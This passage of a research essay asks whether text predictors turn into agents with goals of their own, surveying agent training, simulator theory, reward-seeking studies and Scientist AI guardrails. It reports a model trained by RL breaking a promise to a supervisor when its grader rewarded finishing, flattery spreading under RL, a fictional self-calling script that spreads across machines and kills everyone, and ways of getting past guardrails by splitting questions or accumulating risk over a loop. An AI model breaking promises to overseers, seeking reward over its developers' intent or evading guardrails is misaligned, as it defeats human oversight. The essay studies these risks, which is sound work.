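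Their explanation of the improvement also points towards elicitation. They found that RL mostly shifted the model towards strategies it already used some of the time, and that the main change was in how it reasoned about search results. On all five newly solved problems, the starting model found a useful first result but didn't turn it into the right second search. If RL only made existing strategies more common, the starting model would probably have solved these problems too, given enough attempts.

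The comparison between RL and imitation is stronger, though it still comes from one run of each. On the dependent searches, the two models got different results on ten problems, and the RL-trained model solved nine of those. If each model were equally likely to solve each of the ten, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Imitation also made the model's searches much less varied. Over 64 attempts at a question, the imitator tried an average of about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 before training and 46 after RL.

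This may be a case of the problem Ortega and colleagues describe, in which the expert has information that the imitator lacks. Here the expert was a program that wrote the worked solutions from the dataset's answer key, so its solutions always looked up the right page. The model learned to search as if it had the answer key too.

The study provides less evidence about pretraining than the term "base" model suggests, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions in post-training. The model could solve 77 of the 100 hardest questions before the experiment began, but these figures don't show how many of those it could solve because of learning to predict text.

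### Seventy-eight demonstrations

A result from September 2025 seems to strongly confirm the original argument. In *LIMI* ("Less Is More for Intelligent Agency"), Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 78 demonstrations, and it scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test made up of ten long programming and research projects. The same model trained on 10,000 examples from another collection scored 47.8%. They conclude that good agents come from a few carefully chosen demonstrations rather than large amounts of data.

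Xiao and colleagues started with GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model that already scored 45.1% on AgencyBench. They describe it as designed for agent work as well as reasoning and programming, and another group notes that its developers had trained it on artificial records of agents at work. So 78 demonstrations were enough to make an existing agent much better at certain projects, but this doesn't show that so few could turn a predictor of ordinary text into an agent.

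The 78 demonstrations were also long and detailed. Four doctoral students worked with GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept going until each project succeeded. The records averaged 42,400 tokens, or about 3.3 million in all, and included mistakes and recoveries as well as successes. In effect, GLM-4.5 was learning from another agent, whose own training isn't included in the count of 78.

Some of the improvement may be specific to AgencyBench. The demonstrations covered the same two fields as the benchmark. The paper's example of a typical request, a browser version of the board game Gomoku, is also one of the benchmark's ten projects. On seven tests from other benchmarks, with the same tools available, the model's average score rose only from about 42% to 46%.

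The quality of the demonstrations clearly mattered, since two of the three other collections made GLM-4.5 worse on AgencyBench. Model size mattered too, since a smaller model from the same family, with 106 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 34% with the same 78 demonstrations but still scored below the larger model's starting point. This fits the view that demonstrations mainly draw out what a model can already do.

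### Putting agents into the training text

Many developers now write artificial text about agents and train models on it, often in a stage called mid-training, between pretraining and post-training. They would have little reason to do this if ordinary text taught models to act. In mid-training, the model still learns by predicting the next token, but from text that developers have chosen or made for a purpose.

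Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that ordinary pretraining doesn't give models the habits of an agent, so post-training has to teach new skills and good behaviour at the same time. They trained a Qwen3 base model with 30 billion parameters on another 300 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data. To make much of this data, they turned web pages and encyclopedia articles into questions and had a language model write a plan and a first search for each. They then trained both this model and the original base model to imitate the same demonstrations.

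The extra training helped in every comparison. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, it raised scores by 4.5 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the demonstrations. On GAIA, a broader test for AI assistants, it raised them by 1 to 5.8 points, and the original base model scored 67% to 72% after imitation alone. Predicting ordinary text had therefore supplied much of what the agent needed, though less of what it needed for long searches.

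Other developers report the same shortage of suitable text. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes searching for passages that explain how to do something in several steps and rewriting them as conversations between a user and an agent. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) reports that good records of agents are scarce and cover only a few kinds of task. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) addresses the gap between finished work and the thinking behind it, which matters for premise 1. The researchers had AI agents reconstruct how someone might have developed finished software, then trained a model to predict the thoughts and actions in these reconstructions but not the tools' results.

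This counts somewhat against premise 1 but doesn't refute it, because models may not yet predict human text well enough. The method is also still prediction, so a defender could say that developers have only given the predictor more of the right text, as a prompt with examples does on a smaller scale. That reply is reasonable, but 300 billion tokens is far more text than a prompt supplies, and agents wrote much of it, whereas the original argument was that ordinary human writing would be enough.

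Testing base models directly as agents would help, but it is hard because, according to *APTBench* (2025), they struggle to carry out tasks over many turns. *APTBench* instead turns successful agent runs into multiple-choice questions and passages to complete. Scores on these predict a model's ability as an agent after post-training better than scores on general tests do. The developers of IQuest-Q1 use the ordinary training loss to measure how well a model predicts unseen records of competent agents.

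Both methods suggest that base models contain different amounts of knowledge about acting, and that this knowledge matters later, but neither shows that a base model can act. A model may recognise the best next command among four options when someone else has made all the earlier choices correctly, yet fail when it has to continue from its own mistakes. Yao and colleagues did get a base model to act in 2022, with exemplars and fairly short tasks. Anyone who repeats the experiment with a recent model will have to check its training data, because results from a model mid-trained on records of agents can't show what a model can learn from ordinary text.

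Training a model to act also seems to work best when it builds on broad general abilities, roughly as the people who made the argument in 2022 expected. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that imitating only agent data made a model a worse agent, while mixing in ordinary instructions and reasoning made it a better one.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, trained models inside the programs people actually use to run agents, to see what RL does for an agent that already works. In one experiment, published in July 2026, a 30-billion-parameter model first imitated 892 successful runs by a stronger model, then practised with RL on 343 everyday office tasks, such as reading email or updating a support ticket. The researchers then gave it three attempts at each task in a separate benchmark, using a simple loop.

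| Tasks on which | Before training | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one of three attempts succeeded | 39.8% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| all three attempts succeeded | 14.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |

Imitation did more to widen the range of tasks the agent could sometimes do, while RL mainly made it more reliable. This is what we'd expect if RL draws out existing skills. But when the agent ran inside Codex, OpenAI's more complicated program, RL raised the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts from 35% to 52%. Three attempts are too few to tell whether the agent couldn't solve the additional tasks before RL or just rarely did.

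Yu and colleagues compared 100 runs from before RL with 100 from after it. RL made the agent more likely to check its work by reading back what it had written, to complete a task after a command had failed, and to use the tools designed for each job. But recovery from errors was still the weakest skill they measured, and they suspect it may need its own data or training methods.

This matters for premise 4 because long tasks depend on recovery. This model was still poor at recovery after pretraining, imitation and RL on a few hundred tasks. The best commercial models succeeded on all three attempts about twice as often. Their developers have not said how much of that difference comes from better predictors and how much from more RL.

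AI companies also use a growing share of their training compute for RL. RL could need a lot of compute whether it creates agency or only elicits it. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, and each attempt is as long as the average demonstration in LIMI, the model has to process about 8.5 million tokens for each success it can learn from. The growing use of RL does show that companies have found no prompt that achieves the same result with less compute.

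### Which kinds of cheapness survive

Agency still takes little engineering if that means writing the agent loop, which can be about 100 lines long. Much of the work has moved into training. For RL, developers need tasks, a safe place for the agent to attempt them, and a way to check the results. Each of Yu and colleagues' office tasks came with its own environment and checking program, but AI agents did most of the building, so even this work may take little human labor.

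The claim about *data* holds for a model that has already had some training as an agent. A few hundred tasks, or even 78 good demonstrations, can make a large difference to such a model. The claim is much weaker for a model trained only on ordinary text. That model can do short tasks with one or two examples, but developers who want agents for long tasks have found it worthwhile to train on hundreds of billions more tokens.

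The claim is weakest on *compute*. Training a modest agent takes little of it. Zhai and colleagues' RL run took 55 hours on a single graphics processor, though that was still about 275 times as long as imitation took on the same questions. For the strongest agents, the extra training is itself a major expense, whether it creates their skills or only makes them dependable.

None of this settles whether agents can be built quickly. Spending more can shorten most of these jobs by running thousands of practice attempts at once, but someone first has to discover which training works.

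## Whether an agent called up by a prompt has goals of its own

An agent can pursue a goal well without having that goal as its own. A barrister may work hard to get one client acquitted, then prosecute someone else for the same kind of crime a month later. The 2022 argument requires a predictor that works roughly like this, taking each goal from whoever writes the prompt. Some people read it as making a stronger claim, that the predictor has its own goals, which persist whatever the prompt says.

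### The model and the agents it simulates

In *Simulators*, janus separates the network, which applies the same rule to any text, from the agents that the text describes. janus compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does. If the student fails an exam, that is evidence about the student's knowledge and not about those laws, which would govern a better student just as well. So "Is GPT an agent?" combines a question about the network with a question about the agents it simulates, and janus thinks it is much less awkward to look for agency in the simulated agents. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested something similar soon after GPT-3 came out. To him, it looked less like an agent than like a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them.

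janus states the "prediction orthogonality thesis", on which a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows from an older thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, if we add that agents are predictable in principle. It describes what prediction permits, and a particular model may still simulate many agents badly.

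The thesis also implies that better prediction does not necessarily produce more successful agents. Ambitious villains in fiction often ruin their own plans through overconfidence, so the most accurate prediction may be that a villain's next move is a fatal mistake.

### Would a predictor want easy text?

A model that plays roles might also have a goal of its own, and accurate prediction is the obvious candidate. janus reports a remark by Gwern that long-time users of GPT come to see it as an agent whose only concern is playing roles. janus replies that an agent that valued correct prediction should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Pretraining does not reinforce any of this behavior, because the text comes from the dataset whatever the model predicts.

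Suppose a passage can open with either of two words, each equally common in real text. The rest of the passage carries an average penalty of 2 bits after one word and 10 bits after the other. A predictor that gives each opening a probability of 1/2 has an expected penalty of 1 + 6 = 7 bits. If it instead gives 90% to the opening with the easier continuation, its expected penalty on the opening rises from 1 bit to 1.74. The rest still averages 6 bits, because the real text determines which opening appears. Training therefore pushes the predictor back towards 50%. If developers instead let the model write the passage and rewarded it for a low total penalty, training would reward steering, because the model could reduce its expected penalty to 2 bits by always choosing the easier opening.

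This seems to describe correctly what pretraining rewards, but it doesn't prove that no pretrained network has aims. Training wouldn't penalize a tendency that never affected the model's predictions during training, so such a tendency could persist. janus makes the claim only for a model that has really learned the prediction objective.

One forum commenter thinks that good prediction requires agency. For example, a prompt might give a scrambled version of someone's password and say that the password comes next. A person who badly wanted to predict it could try billions of candidates on a computer, or pay the author to reveal it. Another commenter replied that a model in pretraining has to give its probabilities immediately, with no chance to act first. Running the model in a loop can let it act first, but then the goal of finding the password comes from the prompt.

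### Learning from people who want things

Another forum commenter argues that language models show "an enormous amount of agency". They write plans nobody requested and can usefully control robots without further training, and it took only a few weeks in 2020 for someone to connect OpenAI's model to a command line. The commenter's explanation is that nearly all the models' training text comes from agents, so learning to predict it is a form of imitating agents. Someone replied that the models still show no drive to change the world to their liking, and produce nothing more once they have responded.

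I think both can be right, since the comment is about competence and the reply is about holding a goal. Learning from agents doesn't give a model one overall aim, because the people who wrote the text wanted incompatible things. But most people want to stay alive and to have other people's approval, and a good prediction of a human-like character will include such wants even if the prompt never mentions them. A simulated agent's goals can therefore go beyond the task someone gave it.

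Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised) offers a more serious challenge. He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, meaning roughly that a system keeps finding ways to reach a result when obstacles come up. Long tasks are full of obstacles, so Soares says that an AI that started to succeed at them without wanting more would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

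An agent that gets a traveller to Rome despite two cancelled flights wants, almost by definition, to get the traveller there. That doesn't mean it will want anything under a different prompt. One critic of Soares predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing a novel with foreshadowing, without goals that hold across situations. The critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI novels would win at least half their blind comparisons with novels picked at random from an American bookstore. If that happened, the critic gave an 85% chance that an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Another commenter objected that the disagreement was almost entirely about what "tool-like" means, and that nobody knew how to measure it.

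The pseudonymous writer porby calls a model "goal agnostic" if we can't usefully describe it as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being that of a powerful optimiser that resists correction. A calculator qualifies, and porby thinks most base models roughly do too, because what they write depends so heavily on the text so far. In porby's view, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on rare and distant rewards does not qualify.

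A calculator is still a tool when it is part of a machine that has unconditional preferences. porby says the same of language models, except that a prompt is enough to build the larger machine. The base model remains goal agnostic even if the system made of the model and the prompt is not. This is consistent with most of what Soares says, since the system can have goals for as long as the prompt lasts.

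The condition about random samples is less reassuring than it seems, because people don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion calls up a dangerous agent, a random sample will look safe, but anyone who wants that agent can write the prompt.

### Rivals, scene changes and edited prompts

It makes more sense to attribute goals to the agents a model simulates than to the model itself. Marks and colleagues had a base model continue a story in which Linda and David want the same job. If the characters' goals belonged to the model, it would want Linda to get the job and also want her not to. Similarly, if one model plays both buyer and seller in a negotiation, one simulated agent pushes the price down and the other pushes it up, and a more capable model may do both more skilfully.

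The characters' goals may still not explain everything that happens. Marks and colleagues discuss "narrative agency", in which the model simulates a story with a direction of its own. A helpful assistant might gradually become corrupt without ever planning to, like the chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, because that is how such stories go, so someone who understood the character perfectly could still fail to predict what it would do.

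A scene change can end a simulated agent's pursuit of its goal. If a smuggler is halfway through a plan when the next line reads "Ten years later, in Lisbon", the smuggler may never appear again. An agent with a lasting goal would avoid writing that line, but a predictor writes it wherever such lines usually occur. Although the network does nothing to protect the goal, the agent it simulates might. If the prompt describes a program that wants to keep running, and the loop lets it write files, a likely continuation is that the program saves its plan and arranges for someone to restart it. The goal could then outlast the scene because it is stored in a file.

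Suppose an agent is halfway through booking a trip to Rome, and someone edits its history to replace Rome with Oslo throughout, including the flights and hotels. At the next call, the model will most likely carry on booking the Oslo trip, because it has no other record of the task. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue on similar grounds that language-model agents aren't "normal agents". Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour a lot, and any apparent persistence depends on how someone selects and summarises the earlier text.

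They are right about the model, but the prompt is also part of the agent. If someone rewrote the notes of a person with amnesia, that person would go to Oslo too, and we wouldn't say they had no goal. If the editor changed only the opening instruction, it would be harder to guess where the agent would go, because its earlier thoughts would still be about Rome. The goal is in the whole record of instructions and thoughts, so the opening instruction is only one piece of evidence about it.

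Editing the prompt is also a rough test for goals that belong to the model. If a system keeps favouring some result however thoroughly we rewrite its prompt, the preference must come from somewhere else, most likely the model's parameters.

### A character built in by training

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the model will work out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice (heads) or write a program to help poison a city's water (tails). The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it gave substantially higher probabilities to the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model behind it usually gave each result a probability of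 about 50%.

The base model behaves as janus would expect. The post-trained model's predictions are biased towards a preferred result even when the model is writing someone else's words, so post-training has put a preference into its parameters.

Marks and colleagues use a "persona selection model" to explain most of what post-training does. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the product behaves. In several experiments, researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests, and the models began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people. The same training didn't have this effect when the requests explicitly asked for insecure code. These results make sense if training changes the character that the model simulates as the Assistant, because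 someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who does it on request is just following instructions.

If this account is complete, even a commercial assistant's goals belong to a simulated agent, but the character no longer depends on the prompt. Marks and colleagues don't know whether it is. On what they call the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the agency is the Assistant's. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals and plays the Assistant for its own reasons. The coin-flip result doesn't show which view is right, because the Assistant's traits might simply leak into everything the model writes. But when Marks and colleagues gave a post-trained model "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file. They take the lack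 of coherent goals in such text as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a character who lies. Or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, neither the usual character nor its replacement would be lying, but the system would still deceive its users.

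RL can create agency without any characters to draw on. Networks that started from random parameters and saw no human games became superhuman at chess and go through RL. Marks and colleagues expect that much more RL would give language models more opportunity to develop this kind of agency, though they hadn't noticed their account getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

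### Siding with the grader

Unlike pretraining, RL scores a model on what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. Good behaviour alone can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

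The researchers therefore made them disagree. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. They put these beliefs in by training because a model might disbelieve them in a prompt or suspect a test. A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap for any behaviour f as

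grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

In both cases, the other authority wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The models came from different stages of an RL run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool.

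| Stage of RL | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, also tended to grow during RL. In these tests, the documents described preferences about things like quotation mark style. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general.

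This passes the editing test, since the prompt didn't say what the grader wanted. The invented documents supplied the belief, but the late model was much more ready to act on it than the early one. This still falls far short of showing that the model cares about reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that reward-seeking may vary with context, and their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval as an end from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. A defender of the persona account could also say that RL selected a character who does whatever gets good marks.

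The result may not generalise to other training runs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect didn't appear in an attempt to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL.

### Why such a trait would spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes how RL changes a trait that nobody targets. If s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update changes that output's probability, then the average level of the trait changes by

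ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The second term is zero for any trait we can read off the output, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Only the covariance remains, so the trait spreads if the outputs that show it tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and an update makes those answers 10% more likely on average because they happen to score well. The share of flattering answers rises to 22%. If each later update multiplies the odds of flattery by the same factor, the share reaches about 46% after ten updates, even though flattery was never part of the reward.

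Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question included an answer suggested by another person. When these suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. Following the suggestions was a decent way for a weak model to score well, so I wouldn't call this a pure case of a trait spreading by association. But reward-seeking might spread in the same way, since working out what the grader rewards would help in almost any task.

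Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge. Suppose ten environments each have their own trick for scoring well, guessing what the grader will reward works in all of them, and each round of training makes whatever works in that environment 10% more common. After ten rounds in each environment, each trick has been reinforced ten times and guessing a hundred times. Even if guessing started out a thousand times rarer than each trick, it is now about five times as common. After a hundred rounds in a single environment, it would still be a thousand times rarer than that environment's trick.

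Real training is much messier than this, and a strategy can't spread if the model never tries it. But the mechanism gives a reason to expect RL to produce lasting dispositions. That reason doesn't apply to pretraining, which doesn't reward the model for its own actions.

The 2022 argument therefore supports the view that a prompted agent gets its goals from the text. A base model with a prompt and a loop can pursue an aim competently for as long as the text keeps describing someone who has that aim, and the text may also bring in human wants that nobody requested. The argument gives no reason to think the predictor had goals of its own all along. Soares may still be right that success at long tasks goes with lasting wants, because the agents that are best at long tasks have also had a lot of RL.

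## Whether a predictor can be kept as a tool

Developers could use a predictor with no goals of its own as a tool, having it answer questions and leaving all action to people, as Karnofsky proposed in 2012. But if a short program can turn the predictor into an agent, anybody who writes that program will end this arrangement.

This inference holds only if someone can call the model many times, someone with that access wants an agent, and the model predicts text well enough for the agent to matter.

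A company that runs a model on its own servers can cap the number of calls, watch for loops and cut customers off. It loses these controls if it publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. A cap also does little to stop a patient person, who can run a 50-step loop by copying text back and forth by hand. Plenty of people want agents, partly for the competitive reasons Gwern gave, and one person is enough to turn the model into an agent. If 100 people each have an independent 3% chance of putting a model in a loop, the chance that at least one does is about 95%.

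Skill is the most doubtful of the three for a model trained only on ordinary text. Such models have completed short tasks when run in a loop, but nobody has shown that they can complete long ones.

A developer can easily decide never to let its own predictor act, but making sure that nobody else ever does is much harder. If predictors are easy to turn into agents, that mainly threatens the second aim.

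### A better way to get paperclips

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac tells the story of a developer who has built a text predictor and has good reasons to think it harmless. The model has better intuition than any human, but it has no goals and no memory between calls. Its longest train of thought is equivalent to about ten seconds of a person's. It has no information about the date or who is using it, and its ideas are never too advanced for a person to check.

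One day the developer needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks the model for the best way to get them. The model suggests buying them online. The developer asks for a better way, and the model answers with a short script, which works roughly like this:

```
ideas = model("list ways to get the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    program = model("write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
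    run(program)
```

Each request also includes a note that the model can call itself again. The developer reads and understands the script but decides not to run it, because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders on Amazon.

Veedrac then imagines that the developer does run it. The script might crash, or it might just order too many paperclips. But perhaps the output of one call identifies how badly the calls are coordinated, and proposes measuring the time left and passing that on to later calls. This requires a new version of the parent program, which later calls can improve. The programs spread to every machine on the local cluster, using a command from the computer's history. Most of them duplicate each other's work, until one branch starts recording its results in a database. That branch becomes much better organised than the others and shuts them down, keeping copies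 of their programs. It eventually kills the developer and, Veedrac implies, everyone else, even though the underlying model never gets any smarter and has no goals at any point.

| Step in the story | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The model suggests the script | Predictive skill, and tuning to give helpful answers |
| The script runs | A person who decides to run it, and correct code |
| The calls organise and improve themselves | Many short thoughts that add up without fatal errors |
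| The programs take over the cluster | Access to the machines, and no security that stops them |
| Everyone dies | Assumed, with no account of how |

The first step has come true, because GPT-4 wrote a simple agent program in 2023. But the developers of Veedrac's model have tuned it to answer questions as well as it can, so it is not a base model. A base model might follow the question about paperclips with another customer's question about staples instead of an answer.

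Prediction also doesn't explain why the script aims for "the most" paperclips when the developer asked for "lots". An agent with the original goal could stop once a large order had gone through. The script also wouldn't work as published, because the model has to make up the command for calling itself, and a misspelt variable name leaves the second request without the idea it is supposed to implement. Somebody would have to fix both faults before anything dangerous could happen.

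The later steps rely on premise 4, that skill at single steps carries over to long tasks. Veedrac assumes that a sufficiently smart model will foresee failures and write programs that survive them. That was a bold assumption about the predictors of 2022, which tended to repeat their mistakes. It is more reasonable for the best models of 2026, but those models have been extensively trained in how to act.

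Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being extremely good at general tasks, which the story calls "optimality", and that agents are just a means such a system finds. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If the developer wants only advice on running a paperclip factory, the model helps invent self-replicating machines that could kill everyone if someone sent them the wrong instructions.

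One could object that optimisation is hard to separate from agency. If the model chose the script because it would bring in the most paperclips, the model was already comparing actions by their results, which is a large part of what we mean by agency. If it chose the script because a helpful assistant would probably suggest it, we should expect the kind of idea a helpful assistant has, not a plan that ends in human extinction. Veedrac concedes that the first script is already an agent and that the model must have worked out what the script would do. The distinction still has practical value, because the developer had a chance to read the script and decline to run it.

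### The best plan a tool could find

Stuart Armstrong had made a related argument in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a tool has to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be smarter and faster than anyone who could carry out the plan. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this explicitly, as a side effect, or by leading people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

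Unlike Veedrac's predictor, Armstrong's tool ranks plans by how well they would work. The argument therefore applies to Gao's recipe, which searches for the action with the best predicted results, but not directly to a model that continues text. The argument also requires that the tool can consider plans that involve itself. One commenter pointed out that Google Maps doesn't give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask the way to Tunbridge Wells. It also can't recommend that you let it drive, because it only compares routes.

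The same discussion raised the possibility of telling the tool to do one limited thing and then stop. But even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, that plan may be to make the tool an agent.

Armstrong's argument is stronger if agents are easy to build. Suppose people could carry out a plan in 200 hours and an agent could do it in ten. If the agent would take 1,000 hours to build, a good tool would recommend leaving the job to people. If it would take only one hour, the tool should recommend building the agent. Somebody would still have to accept the recommendation, as in Veedrac's story.

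### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a powerful AI that isn't an agent. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched an organisation called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, to develop an honest alternative to today's models. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio and others published in February 2025, describes the design, called Scientist AI. It argues that people could lose control of an AI only if it combined intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. A Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and could only estimate probabilities.

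It would also predict something different from what a language model predicts. Suppose there is an even chance that a drug works. Doctors recommend it in writing 90% of the time if it works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. After one recommendation, the probability that the drug works is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6

and the probability that the next doctor recommends it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. A language model learns to estimate the second number, and a Scientist AI should report the first when someone asks whether the drug works. To make this possible, its training data would record most text as "this person wrote X", and the model would have to consider whether X is true as one possible explanation. A sentence about wanting to stay alive then becomes evidence about its author, and the model has no reason to continue it in character.

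A predictor kept as a tool could do much of what people want from agents. For example, it could identify which experiments would most reduce scientists' uncertainty and leave the scientists to run them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) develops the case that the predictor wouldn't acquire goals by accident. Its main requirement is that training must never reward a predictor for the effects of its predictions. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and developers can't choose between versions based on what happened after people used them.

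They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where the published forecast itself sets the chance of "up", between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the number without ever being inaccurate. To steer it towards 5, the predictor would have to give "up" more than a 50% chance at both 3 and −3. Bengio and colleagues define a kind of neutrality between equally likely futures that rules this out. A neutral predictor that favours "up" at 3 must favour "down" by the same amount at −3. It could still steer the number towards zero, by favouring "down" at 3 and "up" at −3. They require the training process to have this neutrality too, because a partly trained predictor will make errors that favour one side.

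They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any given level of accuracy before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000. The proof is simple once we assume that C is limited, but nobody can calculate either number in practice.

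Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, harm occurs only if a predictor checking a mental-health chatbot makes 10,000 particular errors. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, and it shouldn't, because errors in neural networks often have a common cause. If one predictor in a thousand at some level of accuracy has a single flaw that makes it underrate this harm in every conversation, R is at least one in a thousand.

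So far this is a design with a conditional proof. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for the program that labels the training text, but they haven't supplied the program.

### Wrapping a Scientist AI in a loop

Even if the predictor has no goals, someone could add them. A Scientist AI would be better raw material for an agent than a text predictor in one respect, because it is supposed to answer questions about the effects of actions. A program could give it a list of possible actions and choose

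the action a with the highest P(goal | do(a))

The "do" treats the action as an intervention, which avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described.

The 2025 proposal acknowledges the problem, describing a user who repeatedly asks a Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal, uses an outside program to carry out the answers, and feeds in new observations. It proposes a guardrail, a second copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the probability of harm from each question or answer and blocks it if the estimate is above a limit. Bengio and his co-authors add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international treaties.

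In the 2026 version, any agency the system needs goes into separate code that people can inspect. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor remains a tool, but it is used to supervise the agent by forecasting what the patch would do. Independent checks and operating controls supplement the forecast.

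A guardrail that judges one answer at a time can miss risk that builds up over a loop. Suppose the guardrail allows each answer to raise the odds of harm by up to 10%, and a loop makes 50 calls that each come just under that limit. The odds could rise by a factor of up to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, which would raise the chance of harm from one in a thousand to about one in ten. Bengio and colleagues recognise that acceptable answers could add up in this way, and suggest a risk budget for the whole run as one solution.

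The guardrail's estimates also need to be consistent. The probability of an event should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by how likely each one is. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out, a predictor that breaks this rule gives answers that depend on how someone splits the question. A user could then get a dangerous plan approved by asking about it in pieces.

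*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) raises a more general objection. It proves that any program that labels every agent safe or unsafe must mislabel at least one. The proof constructs an agent that runs the program on itself, then acts safely if the verdict is "unsafe" and unsafely if the verdict is "safe". This rules out a perfect guardrail, but a cautious one could still avoid labeling any unsafe agent safe. For example, a program that labels every agent unsafe is wrong about this agent, but the mistake does no harm. The practical difficulty is being cautious without blocking most useful work.

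A guardrail doesn't help if the person who builds the loop can remove it. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, along with the safety of agents that other people build on the predictor. Their design gives a developer a good way to keep its own system from becoming an agent unnoticed, but it can't provide the control over the parameters needed to keep everyone else's copy a tool.

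### Goals in plain language

If people are going to build agents anyway, it may be good that they can build them from predictors. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that "language agents" are much easier to keep safe than agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans in files written in ordinary language, and calls a language model to update them and choose what to do. In one experiment with a simulated town, an agent called Sam Moore spent the day asking for votes, and anyone could open its files and see that its goal was to run in a local election.

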